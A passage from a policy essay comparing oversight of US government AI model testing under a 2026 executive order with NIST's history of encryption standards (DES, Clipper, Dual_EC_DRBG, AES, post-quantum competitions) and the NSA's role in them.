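Unlike Astin, Burns cannot have lost the job over a finding, because he had no time to make one. It is reasonable to worry about a recent Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models and those of its rivals. A rule that he stay out of cases involving his two former employers might have dealt with that, though it would have kept him from working on many of the most important models. But if the Post's account is right, he was removed partly because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which is a separate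 matter from a conflict of interest. Whoever takes the job next will know that the White House can end it within a week. Fall left about six weeks after the first reports that the administration had stopped the Center's publications, though the timing alone does not show that the two were connected.

### What the Center may publish

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted, and described the instruction as part of a White House fight over who should review powerful models and how much to disclose to the public. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability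 reports amid national security push*, described a narrower halt, to reports on the capabilities of leading models.

Some members of Congress objected quickly. In a letter released on June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to let the Center publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross as national cyber director in November (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department about the Center's "unpredictable leadership" and gaps in what it still published (Khanna, 2026).

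The Center continued to publish. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, overstates the change when it describes the Center as having stopped publishing its research. NIST's own list for the second half of 2026 includes evaluations of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, joint work with the British institute, the October guidance on incidents and the draft on measuring uplift. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story, so the Center must have finished and published that evaluation while the reported instruction was in force.

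The halt most likely covered reports on leading American models but not work on Chinese models or general methods. If so, it may have changed less than the headlines suggested. The Center had already tested many models, but the evaluations of named models on NIST's list since the 2025 reorganization are all of Chinese ones. The instruction would then have formalized an existing practice. There can be good reasons for such a rule, since a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help attackers or give clues to where the government has set its classified threshold.

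But selective publication can mislead even if every published report is accurate. Readers of the Center's evaluations learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd praised the Center's public comparisons of the two countries' models, which suggests that his office finds the current selection useful. The evaluations of Chinese models may also have become less complete. Khanna cited reporting that the latest ones no longer covered content manipulation, which he wanted the Center to examine because of its use in disinformation.

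### Money, access and the White House

Congress and the Commerce Department give the Center little money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The companies it tests do not pay it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But by August OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the Center more money and support. A tester that relies on a company to argue for its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company sincerely wants a capable government tester.

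The Center has a weaker position on access than the bureau had, because it needs developers' consent to test unreleased American models. The bureau and the military laboratories that tested AD-X2 did not need Ritchie's consent to obtain it. Outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and check the Center's work on it, but they cannot check its most sensitive work on American models. If a commerce secretary rejected a finding about an unreleased model, a university could repeat the test to settle the dispute only if the developer allowed it.

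The Associated Press (AP) also reported, citing two former government officials, that officials at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which had protested Astin's dismissal 73 years earlier, told the AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan experts.

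Others argue, with some reason, that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. A small unit with an acting head and little attention from the cabinet will not change much, however independent it is, and a warning about a dangerous model is most useful if it reaches someone who can act on it quickly. The AD-X2 affair offers some support for this view. When Astin resigned, he said the bureau could not work well without the commerce secretary's full backing, and that secretary, Weeks, later became one of the bureau's strongest supporters.

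Yet Weeks's support came after outside scientists had reviewed the bureau's work and after he had removed the bureau from Sheaffer's authority. The Center has had no such review, and its budget in November showed no sign of the hoped-for money. Influence inside the White House also does not help people outside it, who need to know whether a finding reached them unchanged, and an informal arrangement makes that harder to find out. In 1953, people who wrote to the bureau about battery additives at least learned from a form letter that the Commerce Department was studying the matter and that the bureau was not giving out information in the meantime.

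## Independence from intelligence agencies and the record on encryption

An agency can also lose its independence to an adviser it cannot do without. NIST has written encryption standards since the 1970s, and for much of that time it depended on the NSA for knowledge it did not have. Critics of this dependence argue roughly as follows:

1. The standards agency lacks some of the expertise its work requires.
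2. The agency that has the expertise also has the job of breaking codes, so a weak standard might suit it.
3. That agency gives its advice in secret.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell good advice from bad.

The advice could still be good, because the NSA protects the American government's communications as well as reading foreign ones, so it has reasons to want strong standards too. But if the argument is sound, people have no better grounds for trusting a standard that the NSA improved than one that it sabotaged. The NSA has improved one encryption standard and probably sabotaged another.

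### The Data Encryption Standard

Until the 1970s the NSA had American cryptography largely to itself, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). When the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single method for encrypting the government's unclassified data, it asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. The NSA decided early on not to enter its own design. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," Dickie George, who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The bureau's first call for designs, in May 1973, drew little response. A second, in August 1974, drew three submissions. George recalled that only two were acceptable, and one of those would have made handling the keys "horrendous". That left IBM's design, which the bureau published in March 1975 and adopted in 1977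 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks over sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round, the data pass through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. Everything else in DES is linear, and a wholly linear cipher is trivial to break, so its security depends on these tables. The bureau published the tables but not the reasons for the numbers in them. At a workshop in September 1977, some participants said they could not fully assess DES because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had revealed sensitive information, which the NSA had asked it not to discuss, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

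Key length caused a separate argument. A 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion possible values, and a fast enough machine could try them all. In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalled first estimating that a $650 million machine could do it in a week. By June 1977, he and Martin Hellman had lowered the estimate to a $20 million machine that would take a day. Diffie reasoned that the NSA would not want a national standard so strong that it could not read the messages, but would get "a terrible black eye" if caught endorsing a weak one. A key that was hard but not impossible to search would have suited the agency well.

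Officials at the bureau said that such a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines, but this estimate did not address Diffie and Hellman's argument, which assumed a machine built for the purpose. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to try every key. The experts therefore largely agreed that a government could afford to attack DES, but disagreed about how long the attack would take.

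The Senate committee investigated in late 1977, interviewing people at the NSA, the bureau, IBM and elsewhere. It concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design", that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions, and that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. It also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. The committee had confirmed that the NSA influenced both features that critics distrusted, but it asked the public to accept this influence as harmless based on a study that stayed classified.

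The committee was right about the S-boxes. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for breaking ciphers like DES. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference from round to round. The key cancels out of the difference because the same key bits are applied to both messages in a pair. If a particular difference going into an S-box often produces one particular difference coming out, the attacker can follow the trail to the end and work back to the key.

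DES resisted this attack much better than a cipher with random tables would have. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that he and his colleagues at IBM knew about the attack by 1974. They designed each S-box so that, for any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs would produce the same output difference. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that any trail would pass through many S-boxes. As a result, the attack needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because explaining its design choices would have revealed the technique to other countries.

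It is still unclear who deserves the credit. Coppersmith gave it to IBM and mentioned "technical advice" from the NSA, but George said of the NSA, his own agency, "We had to change the S-boxes." George had spent a year going through the agency's papers and found that its teams' notes sometimes conflicted.

The critics had the better case on key length. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56, according to a declassified history of the NSA by Thomas Johnson, which is held by the National Security Archive and excerpted by SolarSPELL, a digital library. Each bit removed halves the work of searching for a key, so a 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. Participants in the bureau's 1977 workshop considered 48 bits unacceptable and 64 better than 56, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*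 by Smid (2021), who ran NIST's work on encryption after the workshop.

The NSA helped to strengthen DES against an attack that any good mathematician might one day discover, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which would weaken DES against trying every possible key, the attack that most favors whoever has the biggest computers. Outsiders suspected both the tables and the key, and they could not have known that only the suspicion about the key was justified. In 1997 volunteers who pooled thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. No public evidence shows when the NSA could first do the same.

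### A statute for civilian control, and a memorandum

The bureau had chosen to ask for help with DES. In September 1984, however, President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director "national manager" for the security of telecommunications and computer systems, with authority to approve all standards for them, as the GAO, Congress's auditor, later described it. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive and so removed the bureau from the work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, obtained the memorandum and quotes it in a publication titled *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

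Congress reversed this with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the bureau, soon renamed NIST, responsible for writing the standards for sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers, drawing on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. In March 1989 the NSA's director and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum on how the two agencies would cooperate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) described the memorandum as a measure to strengthen protection.

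The GAO was more critical of the memorandum. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee that NIST seemed to have granted the NSA "more than the consultative role envisioned in the act". His main example was a working group, with three members from each agency, that would review all plans for new security techniques before the public saw them. If the two agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could go from there to the president. Nobody was to act on the issue in the meantime.

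The act let the president overrule a standard, but he had to notify two committees of Congress promptly. The memorandum made it possible to stop a standard before it existed, when no notice to Congress would be required. NIST also agreed to request the NSA's help on all matters of cryptography and to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without repeating the evaluation.

NIST answered that the working group would review only proposed research and would have no power to approve standards. It said the NSA had presented compelling security concerns that justified an early review. Socolar replied that even then the NSA could badly delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He also acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary, who might keep firm control in practice.

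Both sides had a reasonable reading of a vague text. But the episode suggests that a statute alone may not secure NIST's independence. Congress had given NIST final authority, and within about fifteen months NIST signed away part of it, at least on paper. NIST still needed the NSA's goodwill because the act had not given it cryptographers to match the NSA's.

### The escrowed encryption standard

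In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip that would let the government listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two escrow agents, one of them NIST, would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the conversation. The chip used a classified algorithm called SKIPJACK, with an 80-bit key.

NIST did little of the design work. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, NIST (1994) said that the concepts came from the NSA, which was responding to the needs of law enforcement. In fiscal year 1993, NIST contributed about four years of staff time and $10,000 in travel.

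NIST proposed the scheme as a federal standard in July 1993 and received comments from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were opposed, NIST reported in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The count overstates how many people had thought about the scheme independently, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of those 298 responses. But 19 of the 22 industry organizations and seven federal bodies complained that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system. A member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free". Fifteen industry organizations objected to the secret algorithm.

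The commerce secretary approved the standard anyway in February 1994. NIST answered objections to the secret algorithm by saying that SKIPJACK had no trap doors or known weaknesses, and that publishing it would let others build devices that used it without the escrow. When twelve individuals questioned the NSA's role, NIST cited the NSA's expertise and its legal duty to advise other agencies. NIST also pointed out, correctly, that nobody had to use the standard; even federal agencies could keep using DES.

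The government gave five outside experts access to SKIPJACK to check the algorithm, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Smid recalled that this changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system's escrow protocol, which was supposed to guarantee the government's access. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers agreed with the five experts that the algorithm itself was strong. Smid wondered whether a larger community would have caught the flaw in the protocol.

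By 2001 the government had virtually abandoned key escrow. Manufacturers had feared that foreign customers would not buy products to which the US government held the keys. The government had openly declared the access it wanted, rather than hiding a weakness, but key escrow still harmed NIST. Its parent department was supposed to help American companies sell abroad and now appeared to be working against them.

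### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys come from random numbers. A computer usually makes these with a generator, which expands a small secret into a long stream of digits that should look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. Someone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST recommended four generators, and one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

It relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, which is easy. But if the curve is large enough, someone who sees only the starting point and the result has no practical way to find the number. The standard gave two fixed points, P and Q, for everyone to use.

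The generator holds a secret number, *s*, and repeats two operations. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs all but 16 bits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies P by *s*, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next *s*.

Suppose that someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can then proceed as follows:

1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives back the point *s*Q.
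2. Multiply that point by *d*. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the result is the point that the generator uses to make its next secret.
3. Read off the coordinate, which is the next *s*, and compute everything the generator will produce from then on. A little more real output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

Nobody can feasibly find *d* from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and used it to calculate one point from the other. The points would look no different. A designer can remove this suspicion by deriving the constants through a published procedure that leaves no room for choice, but the NSA supplied P and Q without one.

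Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described this possibility at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone had the number. NIST kept recommending the generator for six more years, although an appendix included instructions for cautious users to make their own points.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness and pushed the generator through the standards process. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from the revised standard in June 2015. Michael Wertheimer, who led research at the NSA, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007. No outsider has shown that the NSA ever held *d*, but an innocent explanation would have to account for both the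 documents and the missing recipe.

DES in 1977 and Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 looked alike to outsiders. Both contained unexplained constants that the NSA had influenced, and experts had noticed that such constants could hide something. The DES constants hid a defense against attack, while those in Dual_EC_DRBG very probably hid a backdoor. This strongly supports the claim that outsiders cannot tell good advice from bad, but they can often tell that a design leaves room for bad advice, as Shumow and Ferguson did from the published specification alone. NIST could have acted on their finding in 2007 without knowing the NSA's intentions.

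NIST began an internal review in November 2013 and arranged for an outside one. A panel of experts examined its dealings with the NSA on past standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Kelsey, *VCAT report on NIST's process review*, 2014). The panel reported to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the present-day form of the body that was slow to defend Astin in 1953. The committee published its conclusions in July 2014 in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. It wrote that NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted" (quoted in NIST's announcement, 2014).

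That recommendation addresses the root of the problem, because an agency cannot reject advice that it does not understand. The recommendation is also expensive to carry out. In the late 1990s NIST's cryptographers were still "a small, dedicated, group", as Smid put it, and they gave great weight to the NSA's comments. Even when NIST decided to choose a successor to DES by open international competition, one of its first steps was to find out whether the NSA objected. According to NIST (2014), the committee also wanted more involvement from academic and industry cryptographers. They could supply some of the expertise that NIST lacked, without the NSA's interest in breaking codes. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response.

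### Who builds the AI benchmark, and who decides

The work of the same two agencies now overlaps on AI. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model under a voluntary framework.

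The three must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" (NIST). *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier draft lacked those words. The order does not mention the Center. The Congressional Research Service's summary of responsibilities lists NIST under the voluntary framework but not under the benchmark, although the order provides for consulting NIST on both.

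The NSA's director makes the decision and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST is not on this second list. Under the order, the NSA's director may ask for NIST's opinion but is not required to.

The order is not entirely clear about what the director decides. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA immediately after a sentence about determining the threshold, so read literally, it has the director set the threshold. Washington Technology read it as having the director rule on each model. The order gives neither task to anyone else, so the director probably does both.

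The Computer Security Act made NIST the decision-maker and the NSA its adviser. The president's order reverses those roles for the AI benchmark, with NIST as one of several advisers. The order does not obviously conflict with the act, which covers the protection of federal computers, not the hacking ability of private companies' products. The choice is also defensible, because the NSA knows far more than NIST about how skilled attackers break into networks.

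The NSA does not have all the expertise needed to judge how dangerous an AI model is. That requires knowledge of both hacking and AI testing, including how to get a model to show the most it can do. The Center had spent two years working on AI testing. The argument that justifies the NSA's control of DES on the grounds that nobody else was competent therefore does not automatically apply to AI models.

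### The framework since August

Officials had until August 1, 2026 to finish preparing the voluntary AI safety tests. On August 3, a White House official said the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about them the next day. By late August, the NSA's deputy director was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" models, though he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

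The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore know less about this benchmark than the public knew about DES in 1975, when the bureau at least published the algorithm and asked for comments.

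*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the government's auditors. Academic researchers and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even a developer's own engineers may not learn how their model scored if they lack a security clearance. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

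Hickok also gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Another argument is that a realistic hacking test might include unfixed software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers whether or not they used AI. A third is that developers could train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, after which their scores would mean little.

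These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide how the officials chose the threshold, how many models have crossed it, or which companies take part. NIST also had a real reason to keep SKIPJACK secret in 1994, given that the government wanted escrow. But the secrecy kept outside cryptographers from evaluating the algorithm, and NIST could offer them only a panel's assurance.

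### A proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. No one outside the process has the expertise to catch mistakes, so the official best placed to notice a badly chosen threshold is the one who chose it.

Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the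 final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable.

Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to covered models, such as operators of power grids or banks. The order contains no such criteria. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, which would restore, for this part of the framework, the division of labor that Congress chose in 1987. Writing public criteria that applicants can check themselves against is ordinary work for NIST, and it is hard to object to on grounds of secrecy.

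The assessors would probably catch technical errors, which is Liu's main purpose for them, but they would do less to address a conflict of interest. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, and those relationships would help with speed and access, but a laboratory that depends on defense contracts has some reason not to contradict the NSA. The SKIPJACK panel suggests another limitation, since cleared experts can be right about everything the government shows them and miss a flaw in something it doesn't. An assessor would need to see how officials chose the threshold as well as how models scored against it, and someone would have to publish at least the assessor's general conclusions. Otherwise the public would have to trust the assessor instead of the NSA.

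### How far the encryption parallel goes

As with encryption, an intelligence agency with its own interests makes a technical judgment in secret, and the standards agency working alongside it has no power to reject the result. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds software flaws would be useful for that. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer may be asked to share it before release, which gives the NSA some reason to set the threshold low. There is no evidence that it has done so, and a low threshold could equally reflect honest caution.

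The parallel with encryption standards fails because a bad benchmark would do a different kind of harm. People use an encryption standard to protect their secrets. If the NSA could predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG, it could secretly read the messages of anyone who relied on the generator. A benchmark measures how dangerous a model is, and a bank does not have to install it or even know that it exists. If the benchmark is badly made, officials may overlook a dangerous model or trouble a developer over a harmless one, but nobody's messages become readable.

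Errors should also come to light sooner. After a model's release, other people can test its hacking ability, and its use in attacks may leave evidence, whereas nobody could test whether the NSA knew *d*. But these checks come after release, and the benchmark is meant to find dangerous models before then. They are also better at exposing a threshold that is too high than one that is too low, since a developer that handed over a harmless model might never learn that it didn't need to.

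Developers are more like Clipper's users, because they give the government something they want to keep secret. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, much as manufacturers expected few foreigners to buy Clipper. The order does not make the benchmark a certificate for buyers, so this distrust would become a serious problem mainly if companies or officials began to present the benchmark as one.

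The Center already tests American models before release, so it could provide part of the missing check. If it published how those models compared on its own test, and the government disclosed which ones the NSA had designated, outsiders could see whether the designations roughly matched the models' abilities. The order doesn't require either disclosure, though neither would reveal any questions from the classified benchmark.

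## Public competitions and open review as a source of trust

NIST has also earned trust in its encryption standards through public competitions, and this trust depends less on who advises the agency. Several times since 1997, it has published candidate methods, invited anyone in the world to try to break them, and standardized only methods that survived. A bank that distrusts both NIST and the NSA can still check who attacked the winning method and what they found.

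### The Advanced Encryption Standard

By 1997 the DES key was too short, and NIST needed a successor. In January it announced a competition and asked for comments on its draft requirements. In September it formally called for a cipher that would encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, accept keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and be free for anyone to use. Entrants had to publish their whole design and the reasoning behind it, which IBM had not done for DES.

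NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15 as complete. At the first conference, in California in August 1998, the designers presented their ciphers to an audience full of rivals. Biham, Shamir and four others produced an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, the day it was presented. Participants compared attacks and speeds at a second conference, in Rome in March 1999, and that August NIST chose five finalists. At the last conference, in New York in April 2000, NIST asked participants what they thought of each finalist. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, did best, with 86 in favor and 10 against. NIST chose it that October and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, after another comment period.

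Rijndael's lookup table comes from a short published formula. The cipher's designers wrote that anyone who still suspected a trapdoor could replace the table with another. The NSA took part in the review and judged all five finalists good enough for unclassified data. Outsiders no longer had to decide whether to believe the NSA, because they could judge the ciphers by two years of other people's attempts to break them.

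The choice still took judgment. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough, and it preferred Rijndael's speed and flexibility to the larger safety margin of another finalist, Serpent. The reviewers also missed a weakness in a common way of programming the cipher, though not in the cipher itself. NIST had considered table lookups safe from attacks that measure how long a computer takes to encrypt, but in 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by timing its replies.

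### Rainbow and SIKE

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. NIST called for "post-quantum" replacements in December 2016, accepted 69 entries the next year, and had narrowed them to 15 by July 2020.

One of the finalists was Rainbow, a method for signing messages. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns. The equations are hard to solve without knowing the hidden structure the designer built into them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, showed how to recover that structure. For the smallest version of Rainbow, the attack took about 53 hours on a laptop.

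SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key by following secret routes between elliptic curves. To make the routes meet, each party also had to reveal where its route carried certain points. On July 5, 2022, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used the revealed points and a theorem published in 1997.

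NIST standardized neither Rainbow nor SIKE. But Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so surviving years of attacks was weaker evidence of security than it had seemed. Users were safe because NIST had other candidates and had not rushed. In August 2024 it published three standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dustin Moody, who leads this work at NIST, said every round so far had removed at least one algorithm over newly discovered flaws.

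NIST was still considering further signature methods in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens one of them, HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such attacks, since the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

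### Rules for recording advice

NIST developed some standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, through its ordinary process rather than by competition. It adopted new rules for that process, NISTIR 7977, in March 2016, after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, a review by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, and two rounds of public comment.

Under NISTIR 7977, NIST must publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard. If NSA employees design an algorithm, NIST will credit the NSA, even where the law forbids naming them. It will also acknowledge comments the NSA makes in private, including at the two agencies' monthly meetings. Drafts normally stay open for comment for 30 to 90 days, and NIST must explain every substantive change. If secret information affects a standard, NIST promises to "make every effort to provide a meaningful summary". Its staff should also analyze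 any constants in a design.

These rules would probably have made Dual_EC_DRBG harder to adopt, because NIST would have had to credit the NSA and ask where the two points came from. But NIST wrote the rules and can change them, and a summary of secret advice can include only what the adviser lets NIST publish. NIST concedes that formal processes are "necessary but insufficient". The rules also cover only cryptography, so they don't apply to the Center's evaluations or the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, although the Center could adopt most of them without new legislation.

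### The disclosures of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Johnson reported that an attack based on these results would almost certainly need a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power.

In a separate announcement two days later, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing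 unreleased models. The companies said the flaws did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they withheld their methods.

Nobody officially named the affected algorithms, so outsiders tried to identify them. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be a conventional attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. As with DES, the NSA gave the public advice without reasons. Following it takes less trust this time because it points people toward algorithms that outsiders have tried to break for years.

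NIST (2026) responded on the evening of December 3. It was still confident in its post-quantum standards, told organizations to speed up their transition, and called for a reassessment of how long the older methods would remain adequate. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring them. It had finished the existing timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), five weeks earlier, almost two years after the first draft. That timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030, meaning that NIST discourages their use (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). NIST noted that earlier transitions had taken 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

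By December 4 Google had announced that from March 15, 2027 its Chrome browser would stop accepting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve. NIST had not published new dates by December 7, so it looks slow at revising its timetable. But NIST was still able to tell people to move at once, because it had started work on the replacements in 2016, when there was no emergency, and they had been ready for two years. An open process cannot produce a sound new algorithm in a week, so it has to start before the algorithm is urgently needed.

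NIST did less well at explaining itself. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, objected that NIST's statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. He wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government on civilian encryption. NIST may not have been free to give more detail. But if the secret findings lead it to change its dates, its 2016 rules seem to call for a meaningful summary of the reasons.

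The NSA is also considering restrictions on who may look for such weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and showing significant findings to the NSA first. It is unclear whether the proposals would be binding.

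The argument for restrictions is strong for algorithms already in use, because attackers can exploit a published weakness immediately while replacing the algorithm takes years, but it is much weaker for candidates that nobody depends on yet. Daemen, Rijmen, Beullens, Castryck and Decru are all Belgian, and none of them could ordinarily have obtained an American security clearance. Academics like them could keep working without one, but perhaps without the help of the strongest models. Soghoian also told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research themselves. The NSA could address much of this objection by exempting work on candidate algorithms.

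### Whether a model can be reviewed like a cipher

Open review of encryption worked under four conditions, and an evaluation of an unreleased frontier model meets few of them.

Everyone could read the candidate ciphers, but only the developer and its chosen testers can use an unreleased model. After release, outsiders can send it questions, but they cannot examine it directly or be sure it is the version the government tested unless the developer publishes the weights.

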